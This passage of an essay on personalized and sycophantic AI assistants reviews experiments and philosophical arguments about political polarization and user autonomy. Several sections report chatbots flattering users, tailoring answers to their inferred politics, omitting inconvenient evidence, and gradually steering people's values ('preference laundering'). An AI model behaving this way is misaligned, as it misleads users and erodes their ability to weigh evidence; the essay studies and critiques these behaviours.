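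That leaves about 45% who preferred something else, even for a personal problem. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people also liked the encouraging chatbot slightly less than the ordinary one. They rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. These differences are tiny, and the last is only borderline significant, but they give no sign that people want more agreement. Ordinary chatbots may already agree about as much as most people like, which would weaken one commercial motive for making them more sycophantic.

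Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether people turn to AI on the questions where it polarizes them. Before each decision, they asked participants whether they would rather use a chat on it or save the chat for a later one. Participants more often wanted help with complex decisions and those with a correct answer, and less often with moral ones. The chatbot was no more polarizing on the decisions where they wanted help than on the others. People who used AI at least weekly outside the experiment also moderated their positions more than people who used it less.

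None of these choices concerned a political stance. People who like an understanding listener when they describe a quarrel may want something different when they ask about immigration. Someone who tries three chatbots for a few minutes each may also prefer a different one after a month.

### Repeated use over days and weeks

Results from a single chat may not hold for daily use. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day trial at Google DeepMind with 992 people. Each day, participants spent 15 to 20 minutes talking with a chatbot about their relationships. One group's chatbot had no information about them, another's received summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third's received a profile based on a detailed survey of their lives, habits and personality.

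Participants noticed the personalization and rated the personalized chatbots as knowing them better, but personalization made little difference to several outcomes that critics worry about. People in all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot and to see it as more competent and useful. Each of these ratings rose by about 0.15 points per session, and personalization did not speed up the rise. Repeated use affected the ratings more than what the chatbot knew about the person. But the trial had no group without a chatbot, so some of the increase could reflect participants getting used to the task.

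After the first session, both groups with personalized chatbots were unexpectedly less inclined to follow the advice than the group without personalization. At that point, the chatbot with a memory had no earlier conversations to draw on, only instructions on how to personalize its answers, so those instructions may have put people off. The tests of profiles described earlier also suggested that the instruction accompanying personal information can matter as much as the information itself.

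The trial also tested whether people would accept bad suggestions from the chatbot. Participants judged its ideas for unusual uses of a household object, and some of these ideas were impossible. Personalization did not lead them to accept more of the impossible ideas. People whose chatbot had a memory accepted more of the plausible ones, but the researchers treat that result as exploratory.

The trial did not measure political beliefs, and the chatbots used only what participants had disclosed. Akbulut and colleagues also note that they did not test personalization combined with sycophancy, the combination that critics of personalized values fear most. The closest political evidence they cite is a large persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues. In that study, tailoring arguments to a person's background or existing attitudes added only a little to a chatbot's persuasiveness, compared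 with changing the model's training or rhetorical strategy.

Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study tested repeated sycophancy. Participants' certainty stayed flat or fell slightly from session to session, though it would be expected to rise if each conversation built on the one before. They did increasingly feel that the chatbot understood them. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

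This could affect beliefs indirectly. In the simulations described earlier, a sycophantic chatbot misleads people mainly when it supplies a large share of their evidence, and friends who disagree reduce that share. Someone who starts consulting an agreeable assistant instead of a blunt friend loses a source of disagreement, even if no single conversation changes their mind. However, participants in the study did not spend less time with other people, and the study did not test whether they heard less disagreement.

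### When users set the stance themselves

In these experiments, the researchers set how much the chatbot would agree and didn't tell participants, whereas the first neighbour in the proposal would knowingly choose the assistant's values. The experiments were also short, lasting from a few minutes to three weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues, whose chatbots kept no memory between sessions, regard it as an open question whether the effects grow or level off over months or years. The experiments therefore can't show what happens to people who give an assistant their own politics and then rely on it for a year.

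The effects may be weaker than in the experiments when people choose an assistant's stance themselves. Someone who has asked for agreement has reason to discount it, whereas Rathje and colleagues' participants saw agreeing assistants as unbiased. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, agreement had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. This is only a correlation, and people may have called the adviser objective because it convinced them. People who set a political stance may also already hold firm views, which would leave the assistant less room to harden them.

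Other evidence suggests stronger effects. The warning-label experiment described in the previous section found that people can trust a sycophantic chatbot less and still be swayed by it, so knowing about a slant may not protect them from its influence. An assistant told to take one side could also leave out the opposing points that seem to have moderated people in Conlon and Schwardmann's study. And a user who sets a stance once may read the answers for months and could easily forget having chosen it.

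A study that followed volunteers for several months could test these predictions. Researchers could recruit people who want an assistant that shares their politics and turn on that setting for a random half, while the rest use the same assistant with its default behaviour. Comparing people who choose a stance with people who don't would be misleading, because the two groups would differ from the start. A third group without an assistant would show whether the default behaviour changes anyone. Besides measuring how extreme and certain participants' views are, the researchers could ask them to state the best case against their own position. People who lose the ability to do that may be in an epistemic bubble even if their opinions haven't moved.

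## How private effects could divide a public

Assistants that harden their users' views can divide a public only if many people choose them. The results of experiments on what people choose seem to conflict, mainly because some experiments compare agreement with opposition and others compare it with neutrality.

### How many people want an assistant on their side

People prefer an assistant that shares their opinion to one that opposes it. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) had 1,000 people spend three to five minutes discussing a controversial topic with a version of GPT-5 that argued for one side. One such topic was whether space exploration is worth the money. Participants who happened to get a model on their own side rated it as more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive. The researchers also made the model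 extroverted or introverted, but matching the participant's personality had little or no benefit.

Hall and Hart (2026) had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular model with no special instructions. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose AI that agrees"), reports that people enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt that they had learned more, and they wrote longer and more developed messages. The popular model had much the same effects as the validating chatbot. But feeling that they had learned more does not mean that people made better decisions, and a single chat about a relationship is weak evidence about politics.

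In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) studied topics closer to politics. They had 200 people in the United States discuss three proposals: stronger content moderation on social media, a standard four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Each participant talked to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits, disagree where appropriate and stay respectful. Another was told to be mildly sycophantic and a third to be strongly sycophantic, while the baseline received no such instruction. The first column of figures below comes from a separate test, in which a simulated user kept pressing the model to accept a wrong answer.

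| Version | Correct after repeated pressure | Discussions after which opinion was further from neutral | Discussions after which confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

Participants liked the most accurate version least, rating their satisfaction with it at 3.76 and their trust in it at 3.73 on five-point scales, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. Yet neither sycophantic version was rated significantly higher than the baseline, which fits Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that people gain nothing they value from extra agreement. The differences in the third column are raw percentages, and the four versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's opinions at all. Naveed and Fain also can't tell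 whether people disliked the objective version because it disagreed with them or because of how it disagreed.

Many people prefer neutral answers even to ones that favor their own side. Researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford asked a representative sample of 10,000 Americans whether AI answers to political questions seemed slanted. Andrew Hall, one of the Stanford researchers, said that people preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their party, according to Jewish World Review's *AI politically biased*. *Artificial Intelligence Circumvents Identity-Driven Biases in Source Selection* found a similar but small preference (0.23 standard deviations) among 284 people doing a political fact-checking task with money at stake. They chose AI over partisan sources from their own side, although they recognized that both were equally competent. Dolan (2026), in *News chatbots that present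 multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust*, describes research in which even people with strong conspiracy beliefs responded well to balanced news chatbots.

These results are consistent if people dislike being opposed more than they want support. An openly partisan assistant would then attract fewer customers than critics fear, but this preference would protect people less against a quietly agreeable one. Since Rathje and colleagues' participants saw agreeing chatbots as unbiased, someone looking for a neutral assistant may choose one that takes their side.

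### Assistants built for one political side

A few companies already market assistants to people who distrust the mainstream ones. Elon Musk's company xAI has promoted Grok as an alternative to chatbots that it considers too left-wing, and Gab, a social network with a largely right-wing following, offers a chatbot called Arya. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* describes a Washington Post analysis that put political questions to the models behind Grok, Arya, ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. The article suggests that the major assistants are less neutral than they sound.

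A chatbot marketed as conservative may not behave that way. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* treats it as an open research question whether the new conservative chatbots are in fact less liberal. In the simulated conversations in *AI Pandering*, Grok, like ChatGPT, adapted to the user's apparent politics. A left-wing user who argues with Grok might therefore get answers further to the left than its branding implies.

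Usage figures are also a poor measure of demand for a political stance. Grok is built into X, Musk's social network, so many people use it because it is convenient, for example to check a football score, and not for its politics. To measure demand for the stance, researchers would have to offer people the same assistant with and without that stance and see which version they kept.

Political conflict could raise that demand. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Some first read a short message saying that the model was biased against their party. The message reduced their trust in AI and their willingness to use it, and the conversation corrected their misconception 28% less than in a neutral control group. Politicians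 or rival companies that spread such messages could drive people away from a shared assistant, even if most of them would have preferred to stay. Once users have split by party, each product gets feedback from only one side, so models that began identical could diverge.

A partisan product also differs from an assistant whose stance users can set, because its customers accept a package of views chosen by the owner. *AI's Political Architecture*, which presents work by Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, describes two ways this market could develop. Competing models might offer a healthy range of informed political views, or a few billionaires might come to control another part of the media. The outcome depends more on who writes the assistants' values and whether users can change them than on how many assistants there are.

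### How small pushes add up

Suppose people rate their support for immigration from 0 to 100. One political group averages 40 and the other 60, so the gap between them is 20 points. A share *s* of each group uses an assistant that moves its users *d* points further toward their group's side. Then

new gap = old gap + 2 × *s* × *d*

The factor of 2 is there because both groups move. If everyone uses the assistant and it moves each person 2 points away from the other group, the gap grows by a fifth, from 20 points to 24, even though no user would notice a 2-point change in their own opinion.

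The gap grows much less if fewer people use the assistant. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports a May 2026 poll of 1,892 people, weighted to represent registered voters, in which only 15% said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 53% for social media. If 15% of each group used the assistant, the gap would grow from 20 to 20.6. This is probably too low an estimate for the future, because people who never look up candidates still ask assistants about wages, crime and schools.

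The formula also assumes that everyone in a group leans the group's way, which is rarely true. Suppose that only 70% do. An assistant that follows each person's own opinion about immigration pushes the other 30% in the opposite direction, so each group's average moves by

(0.7 × 2) − (0.3 × 2) = 0.8 points,

and the gap grows to 21.6 instead of 24. But an assistant that guesses people's views on immigration from their party, or from what they have said about guns, pushes everyone toward the party line. That brings the gap back up to 24. It also wears away the 30% who disagree with their own side, and these are the people who give the two groups something in common. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu's test, in which views on some subjects changed ChatGPT's answers on others, suggests that inferred personalization can work in this second way.

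*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) also points to people with mixed commitments. In its theoretical model, political distortion in an AI's advice is smaller when what people want politically coincides with what they believe to be true, and it matters most when the two diverge. The first neighbour, who wants less immigration and already thinks it lowers wages, would be a case where they coincide. The distortion would matter more for someone who wants less immigration but doubts that it lowers wages. In the usual picture of an echo chamber, by contrast, the committed partisan is the main victim.

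How long an effect lasts matters as much as its size. If an assistant moves people by one point a month and a fifth of the accumulated shift fades before the next month, the shift levels off at 5 points, where the monthly loss equals the monthly gain. If everyone used the assistant and shifted toward their own group's side, the gap between the groups would grow from 20 points to 30. If four fifths faded each month instead, the shift would level off at 1.25 points and the gap at 22.5. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that durable change in public opinion will be difficult at scale, even with widespread AI use. If so, the real gap would be closer to 22.5 than to 30. Nobody has measured how quickly the shift fades in people who talk to an agreeable assistant every day.

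A shared assistant works differently. Suppose it moves everyone a fraction *k* of the way toward the same point, *c*:

new position = old position + *k* × (*c* − old position)

If everyone uses it, the gap shrinks to (1 − *k*) times its original size. With *k* at 10% and *c* at 50, the group averages move from 40 and 60 to 41 and 59, so the gap falls from 20 to 18.

The gap would be the same if the assistant were heavily slanted. With *c* at 80, the groups move to 44 and 62, still 18 points apart, but average support for immigration rises from 50 to 53. A narrower gap therefore doesn't show that an assistant is balanced, because the assistant could equally be moving the whole country toward its developer's politics.

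All this arithmetic concerns ideological polarization. An assistant could raise affective polarization without changing the gap, for example by explaining the other side's position fairly but attributing it to bad motives.

### Losing common ground without moving apart

A public can fragment without anyone changing their opinion. Milano and colleagues give the example of a teacher who never sees the advertisements aimed at teenagers. They argue that such isolation makes people vulnerable, however sophisticated they are. Teaching consumers to be wary does not end the isolation, and proactive monitoring by platforms and regulators fails because they don't know the context as the teacher does. Milano and colleagues therefore proposed what they call a civic model of governance, meant to overcome the isolation.

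Much of this carries over to assistants. The selective answer about wages cited the largest loss in any of the studies as if it were typical. If a newspaper printed that answer, an economist could complain the next day. In a private chat, the first neighbour reads it alone, and the developer's automatic checks may find nothing wrong because every sentence is true. The second neighbour could have supplied the missing evidence but doesn't know the answer exists.

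The comparison with advertising is weaker in other respects. An advertiser wants to sell something to a person who didn't ask, whereas the neighbour asked a question and can ask another. People have also always taken private advice from doctors, priests and relatives without anyone regarding it as a threat to public debate. But there were millions of those advisers, and they made their mistakes separately. A handful of companies now privately answer hundreds of millions of people, an audience as large as a broadcaster's.

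That privacy also makes public disclosure harder to require. A regulator can make platforms publish their advertisements in an archive, because an advertisement is a fixed text that many people see. Chats differ from user to user, and publishing them would expose their users. People share screenshots of outrageous answers, but not of slight differences in emphasis. Researchers can learn some of what disclosure would show by sending identical questions from many accounts, as the Princeton team did, or by simulating users. *AI Pandering* also examines conversations between real people and chatbots, from a collection called WildChat, to see whether they show the same pattern as its simulations.

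An audit can still miss the problem if it reports only an average. An assistant that leans 2 points right for the first neighbour and 2 points left for the second has an average slant of zero. *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, which examines language models in Brazilian politics, argues that a model can look less polarized on average and still leave out uncomfortable facts to suit each user. Auditors therefore need to compare answers across users as well as average them.

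Checking an assistant's claims elsewhere, as users are usually advised to do, may not restore common ground either. If the neighbours follow ideologically tailored source recommendations like those in *AI Pandering*, they will check different answers against different sources, and each may find support for their own.

Stance setting makes it easier to see what other people are reading than inferred personalization does. If an assistant offered a public menu of stances, the second neighbour could select "argue for less immigration" and read roughly what the first has been reading, much as people can buy the other side's newspaper. A journalist or an economist could do the same and publish objections. Nobody can select a profile built from another person's private conversations. The advantage shrinks if users write their own instructions, and it disappears if the assistant also adjusts its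 answers to what it remembers about each user.

### What research on social media suggests

Several kinds of evidence support the finding that personalized feeds and search results divide people less than the early warnings implied. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017), in *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization among US demographic groups*, found that polarization had grown most among older Americans, who used the internet least. The internet can't have been the main cause among people who were hardly online, though it may still have had some effect. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2023), in *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to on Google Search*, found that people's own choices were more partisan than the results Google showed them.

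The most direct test comes from Facebook. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) found that most of what American adults saw on the platform in 2020 came from like-minded friends, pages and groups, though only a small fraction of what they saw was political or news content. The researchers, who worked with Facebook's owner, Meta, also reduced like-minded content by about a third for a randomly chosen part of a sample of 23,377 consenting users around that year's presidential election. These users saw more content from sources on the other side and less uncivil language, but the change had no measurable effect on any of eight outcomes, including ideological extremity, dislike of the other party and belief in false claims.

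The estimates were precise enough to rule out all but small average effects, which counts against the claim that like-minded content quickly hardens people's views. But the experiment could not show what years of such content had already done. Participants were adults in the middle of a bitter election campaign, and many must have settled their opinions long before. Their feeds also still contained plenty of like-minded content after it was cut by a third. And because the researchers changed individual feeds, they couldn't test what would happen if everyone's feed changed and people began to hear different things from their friends.

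Other studies disagree about whether like-minded media polarize attitudes. *The Conditional Echo Chamber* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, argues that this is because the effect differs by subject. If so, an average over eight outcomes or 30 decisions could hide a strong effect on one issue, possibly immigration.

### Why an assistant is not a feed

A feed shows people material they didn't ask for, but an assistant responds to their questions, which may already be slanted. In 21 experiments with nearly 10,000 people, led by Eugina Leung of Tulane University and described by ScienceBlog, participants tended to choose search terms that fitted what they already believed. Someone who thinks caffeine is healthy might search for its benefits, while a sceptic might search for its risks. A search engine returns a page of links, some of which may disagree. An assistant typically gives one answer,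 so people are less likely to come across something that corrects for a narrow question.

Social media mix many voices, and readers can see who is speaking. The first neighbour might see an article from a union, a cousin's complaint about rents and an angry reply to both. An assistant condenses such material into a single calm account with no visible author, which makes it harder to notice that a view is missing. It may also be more persuasive because it addresses the neighbour's own reasons. The Facebook experiment didn't test anything like this, so its null result may not apply to assistants.

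Assistants have some advantages over social media. Social media show people their opponents at their worst, since insults attract attention. An assistant can explain why someone might want more immigration without insulting the reader, which could make affective polarization less likely even if the explanation is superficial. Users can also question an assistant, unlike a feed. Hruschka and Appel's experiments with chatbots that argued against people's most polarized views suggest that such exchanges can reduce polarization on the issues themselves.

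Facebook's feed was also only one influence on its users, alongside television, friends and other websites. The same is true of assistants for now. If assistants replaced much of the rest, by summarizing the news and answering questions people used to ask each other, a larger share of a person's evidence would come from one source. The simulations of Bayesian users described earlier suggest that this share matters a great deal. The precedent of social media is therefore more reassuring about assistants that people use occasionally than about one that handles most of what a person reads.

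### One assistant for everyone

The alternative to personalized assistants is usually a shared default, which can also influence people. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), participants discussed political questions with models that researchers had given a slant. Participants shifted their opinions and their division of a public budget toward the model's side, whatever their own party. In the earlier arithmetic, the two groups moved toward the same *c*.

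The slant can be unintentional. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* describes research in which AI-written summaries of historical events subtly shifted readers' opinions. The researchers distinguish latent bias, which a model picks up from its training texts, from prompting bias, which appears when a user asks for a political viewpoint. Latent bias is the relevant kind for a shared default because it reaches people who only wanted to know what happened and have no reason to be on guard.

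Some of this influence is welcome. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, conversations with ChatGPT moved people away from mistaken beliefs about the economy. Most of the effect remained even among people who had been told that the model was biased against their party. A common source that brings both neighbours closer to what economists have found would narrow the gap between them for a good reason. But these conversations were about a known error, so they show that an assistant can move people toward expert views on such questions, not that ordinary use generally does. Contested questions about values have no experts in the same sense, and the middle position can be wrong, as it was before the abolition of slavery, when the moderate position was to keep some of it. On these questions, there is no particular reason to think that moving people toward the middle moves them toward the truth.

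A default assistant's values also tend to reflect some groups more than others. Gârbacea cites research in which language models' opinions matched those of liberal, educated and Western groups most closely. When asked what a wedding looks like, models described a Western one. Averaging more people's preferences doesn't necessarily solve this. In her example, 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with careful qualifications. A model trained on the combined ratings learns to be direct with everyone, so the minority's preference disappears from its answers. If the same happened with a moral view, a public split 60 to 40 could end up with an assistant that expresses only the majority's view.

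Shared errors can also make a majority less reliable. If 101 people vote on a factual question and each independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. If they all instead ask and believe one assistant that is right 90% of the time, each voter is more likely to be right, but the majority is right only 90% of the time, because everyone votes wrong when the assistant is wrong.

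Real voters share newspapers, parties and friends, so they never had such independence, and the actual loss would be smaller. Personalization wouldn't necessarily restore independence. If half the public relied on a left-leaning assistant and half on a right-leaning one, people within each half would make the same mistakes. If both assistants ran on the same underlying model, the two halves would also share many of those mistakes. Independent errors require sources that reach their conclusions separately, so it isn't enough for one assistant to adjust its emphasis to please each user.

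## The case from autonomy for letting users choose

Even if assistants that share their users' values harden some opinions, that alone doesn't give anyone the right to stop people from using them. Supporters of user choice appeal to autonomy, the idea that people should govern their own lives and minds. There are four separate arguments from autonomy, and they rest on different premises, so an objection that defeats one may not defeat another.

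### Choosing one's own sources

Adults may subscribe to a socialist magazine or join a conservative congregation without having to hear the other side first. The premises of the autonomy argument are that adults are entitled to choose the sources of their opinions and that an assistant with a chosen stance is one more source. If the first neighbour may buy a magazine that argues for less immigration, they may also ask an assistant to argue for it.

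The comparison with a magazine is the weaker premise, because anyone can buy the magazine and write to its editor, whereas nobody else sees the assistant's answers. The magazine's writers also know nothing about the neighbour, while the assistant may draw on two years of private conversations.

The argument also doesn't show that companies must offer partisan assistants. Freedom to choose between newspapers protects readers from interference, but it doesn't oblige any publisher to print the paper they want. Similarly, a law against partisan assistants would restrict users' freedom to choose, but a company's decision not to build one would not. When only a few companies make capable assistants, a refusal by all of them would work much like a ban, though people could still download an open-weight model and instruct it as they liked.

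### Questions nobody has standing to settle

Another argument, about the limits of authority, holds that informed and reasonable people disagree about contested questions, that no company or state has standing to impose an answer on people who reasonably reject it, and that an assistant with one built-in outlook imposes one.

A developer might hope to escape the problem by averaging everyone's preferences. Gârbacea replies with Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result from 1950 showing that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions at once. Suppose three people rank a left-leaning answer, a right-leaning answer and a neutral one:

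| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Neutral | Left | Right |
| Ben | Left | Right | Neutral |
| Cal | Right | Neutral | Left |

Two of the three prefer neutral to left, two prefer left to right, and two prefer right to neutral. Majority voting therefore produces no overall winner, and whoever picks one makes a value judgement. Gârbacea concedes that the theorem does not apply directly to training language models, which uses numerical rewards instead of rankings. She concludes from it only that no way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral.

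Gârbacea calls her own proposal bounded personalization because accuracy and safety rules stay the same for everyone. It too requires someone to choose one set of bounds for a public that disagrees about them. She proposes open deliberation and procedures for contesting the result, much as legal systems make common rules for people with different values.

Reasonable disagreement supports restraint as much as personalization, because a default that explains several positions and endorses none doesn't impose an answer either. This argument therefore counts against an assistant that takes sides uninvited, but it doesn't show that the assistant must take a side when asked. Its supporters need to add the right to choose one's sources to show that.

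### Influence in a few hands

The argument about power rests on how many people use the same AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI use affects people's control over their own lives, reports that ChatGPT alone has more than 800 million weekly users. If a shared default moves even some of them in one direction, and a free society should keep influence over opinion dispersed, then developers should let users change the default. In *AI Chatbots and Trust* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier adds that AI tools will affect how people learn, express themselves and write laws, which gives for-profit companies opportunities to control much more than conversation.

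User choice spreads out this influence only if users get real control over the content. A company that offers ten stances still decides which ten, and it writes the instructions behind each. The setting for less immigration could produce the best case for that view or a weak one, and the first neighbour might not be able to tell. Letting outside groups write the stances would take more of this power away from the company.

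Gârbacea goes further and calls a uniform assistant a form of manipulation because it makes people more alike. This stretches the word, since manipulation usually involves hiding something or getting around a person's judgement, and a company could publish its default for anyone to criticize. A published default would still have enormous influence, which is reason enough for concern.

### Help in living by one's own values

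The remaining argument is based on the benefit to users rather than their rights. People often fail to act on their own values because they lack information or time. An assistant that knows those values can work out what they imply in a particular case, and so help people think and act better by their own standards.

Cass Sunstein, who had earlier warned against personalized news, is one defender of the case from autonomy. His *Liberal AI* (2026) describes "Choice Engines", AI tools that help consumers overcome poor information and biases while leaving the decision to them. Because people care about different things, these tools would respect freedom of choice partly through personalization. Sunstein also warns that self-interested companies could use the tools to exploit the same biases, and he calls for legal safeguards.

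Deciding which of a person's wishes to serve is a harder problem. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes assistants that distinguish passing wants from values a person would endorse on reflection. If a user mentions healthy living, the assistant would ask what matters to them about health, perhaps the pleasure of being active, instead of trying to improve their blood-test results. The paper also warns that an assistant that guesses at someone's "true" values without firm constraints may project its own interpretation onto that person.

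*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) considers assistants with a fiduciary duty, a legal duty like a doctor's or lawyer's to put the client's interests first. If a user asked such an assistant for the best vape, a strict reading of the duty would require it to refuse for the sake of the user's health, but the paper holds that a fiduciary should be an adviser and not a moral authority.

Gârbacea supports the practical case with a finding that personalized models do 15–30% better than ordinary ones on the LaMP benchmark. But LaMP tests how well models tailor text to a person, so it can't show that anyone made a better decision.

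This argument supports stance setting when the assistant reasons from a user's values, but not when it protects the user's conclusions. In the full answer about wages, the assistant applied the first neighbour's concern for low-paid workers to all the good evidence. The selective answer would please the neighbour but might lead them to back a policy that does nothing for the people they care about.

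### A viewpoint chosen in the open

The Stanford researcher Andrew Hall argues for an openly chosen viewpoint in *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*. He is responding to Trump administration guidance that told developers not to build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

Hall gives the example of a person who asks ChatGPT what they, specifically, should think about restricting gender-affirming medical care for minors. An assistant that finds support for trans inclusion in the person's past chats might give the best case against restriction and leave out the stricter guidelines that several European countries have adopted, along with data suggesting that some treatments could harm children. That material might not change the person's mind, but it would prepare them to talk with someone who disagrees. If the person chose from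 a menu of viewpoints instead, they could get the same argument and know that it presented only one side.

Guessing what users want is also unreliable, because people who ask political questions may be ambivalent, angry, or testing the system. Hall expects a model that guesses to drift toward agreeing with them. Hall's prototype gives a neutral answer first and then offers the menu, so users can compare the partisan answer with the neutral one.

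However, a menu of viewpoints has its own slant. One reader commented that the prototype should have offered more than five viewpoints, including a social democrat and a green, and that some people are progressive on social questions but conservative on economic ones. Being open about a slant may also protect people less than Hall hopes, since the experiments on selection neglect and warning labels found that people often fail to allow for a slant they know about. Hall discloses consulting income from Meta, which makes AI assistants, though the argument doesn't depend on trusting its author.

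### Two conceptions of autonomy

Whether letting users choose an AI's stances serves their autonomy depends on what autonomy is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as a capacity for self-rule, which includes having values that are one's own and not the result of manipulation or deception. Philosophers disagree about what makes a value one's own.

On one view, people are autonomous when they act on their own preferences. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt refined this idea in 1971 by pointing out that people also have desires about their desires. An addict may want a drug and wish they didn't want it. Taking the drug then satisfies a preference the addict doesn't endorse. Stance setting does well by this standard because the neighbour has put a value into words and can reread and endorse it. Inferred personalization does worse because a system can mistake a bad mood for a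 conviction.

Other philosophers, such as Susan Wolf, connect freedom with the ability to recognize good reasons and act on them. Applied to belief, this means a person's view should be able to change when the reasons change. A filter can prevent that. In the earlier calculation, three agreeing points made the first neighbour much surer that immigration had lowered pay, but the neighbour would have become just as sure if immigration had not lowered pay. Their belief no longer depends on the facts, so they have lost some autonomy in this sense, even though they got what they asked for.

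Filters don't always have this effect. Nobody can read everything, and a lawyer has good reason to ask for the strongest arguments for a client. Filters do harm when someone mistakes one side's arguments for the whole case, or can no longer notice when to look further.

Gârbacea relies on both conceptions. She defends personalization because it lets users define their own preferences, but later warns that it may reduce autonomy by making people so comfortable with their current values that they never consider others. She writes that true autonomy requires the capacity to form, evaluate and revise preferences, so her position is consistent only if the personalization she defends leaves that capacity intact. This is doubtful because she would let an assistant freely adapt emphasis, along with style and tone, on the grounds that these mainly affect the user. Changing the emphasis of an accurate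 answer to a contested question can make it one-sided.

The conception based on reasons would let the second neighbour declare that anyone who still wants less immigration isn't responding to good reasons and so isn't thinking freely. A more modest version avoids this danger by requiring only that people have access to the main reasons and can weigh them, whatever they conclude.

### Values the assistant helped to form

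Both conceptions face a problem if the assistant shapes the values it then serves. David Enoch notes in a 2020 article in the *Philosophical Review* that people form preferences and give consent in specific circumstances, usually with heavily restricted options, and that the moral force of their consent depends on those circumstances. If the first neighbour came to care about immigration through months of conversation with an assistant, their choice of a matching stance justifies less than it otherwise would.

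There are some signs of such influence. *Who's in Charge?* found users who treated an AI as an authority figure, and others who appeared to follow word for word the scripts it had written for personal decisions involving their values. In *AI and My Values* (2026), an AI system explained participants' values to them based on their own chats, and some changed how they understood themselves after reading the explanation. That could be self-discovery or suggestion, and the participants may not have been able to tell which. In the same study, 85% of participants worried about companies building profiles of people's values.

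An assistant can also hold people in place. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences change what a person values in ways nobody can foresee, and on Richard Pettigrew, who proposes that rational choice should weigh the values of past, present and future selves:

value of a choice = *w*<sub>past</sub> × value to past selves + *w*<sub>present</sub> × value to present self + *w*<sub>future</sub> × value to future selves

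A system that learns only from a user's history gives all the weight to past selves. The paper's suggested remedy is to update the system's picture of the user quickly:

new profile = old profile + *λ* × (current view − old profile)

Suppose the first neighbour's support for immigration rises from 30 to 60 on a 100-point scale. If *λ* is 0.1 for each conversation, the profile will have reached only about 50 after ten conversations. If *λ* is 0.5, it will have reached almost 60. A neighbour who set the stance in writing could change the sentence instead.

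Fast updating doesn't help when the assistant caused the change, because the profile then tracks the assistant's own influence. Gârbacea calls the worst form of this preference laundering, in which a system gradually moves people toward what is commercially or politically useful, then presents itself as serving their wishes.

Parents, teachers and newspapers also shape people's values, so influence alone is not a sufficient objection. The philosopher John Christman proposed in 1991 that a preference is a person's own if they would not have resisted the way it developed, had they paid attention to it. Someone who learned that an assistant had persuaded them with good arguments might be content, but probably not if they learned that its arguments had been selected to keep them talking. People can apply this test only if they can find out how the assistant influenced them, and few currently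 can.

### The user who asks to be challenged

Users can choose an AI that challenges their views. The first neighbour could write, "I want less immigration, but tell me whenever the evidence is against me." *AI and My Values* proposes building in "mental friction" of this kind, such as reasons for and against a conclusion. Since the neighbour asked for this friction, no one has interfered with their inquiry.

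Gârbacea generalizes the case. Many people, she says, have meta-preferences, such as not wanting to end up in a filter bubble. She suggests that an assistant could satisfy users as far as possible within a limit on one-sidedness. In simple form, it would choose the answer with the highest

satisfaction(answer, user), provided that diversity(answer) ≥ *m*.

If the neighbour sets *m*, the minimum amount of diversity, the limit is an exercise of autonomy. But if the company sets it and the neighbour can't lower it, the limit is an exposure floor and needs a different justification.

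People's wishes can also conflict over time. The neighbour might ask the assistant on Monday to challenge them, then tell it on Friday, after a bad day, to stop arguing. On Frankfurt's account, Monday's wish seems to take priority because it concerns how the neighbour wants to think in general. But by Friday the neighbour might have tried being challenged and found it useless. An assistant that insisted on Monday's instruction indefinitely would be holding the neighbour to a promise they had made only to themselves.

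### Improving someone's beliefs without consent

A floor that users can't remove might still be justified, depending on whom it is meant to protect. In *Paternalism*, Dworkin separates two claims in John Stuart Mill's principle of liberty, that preventing harm to others can justify interfering with a person and that the person's own good never can. Hardly anyone disputes the first claim. So the charge of paternalism applies only to a floor meant to improve the neighbour's own beliefs.

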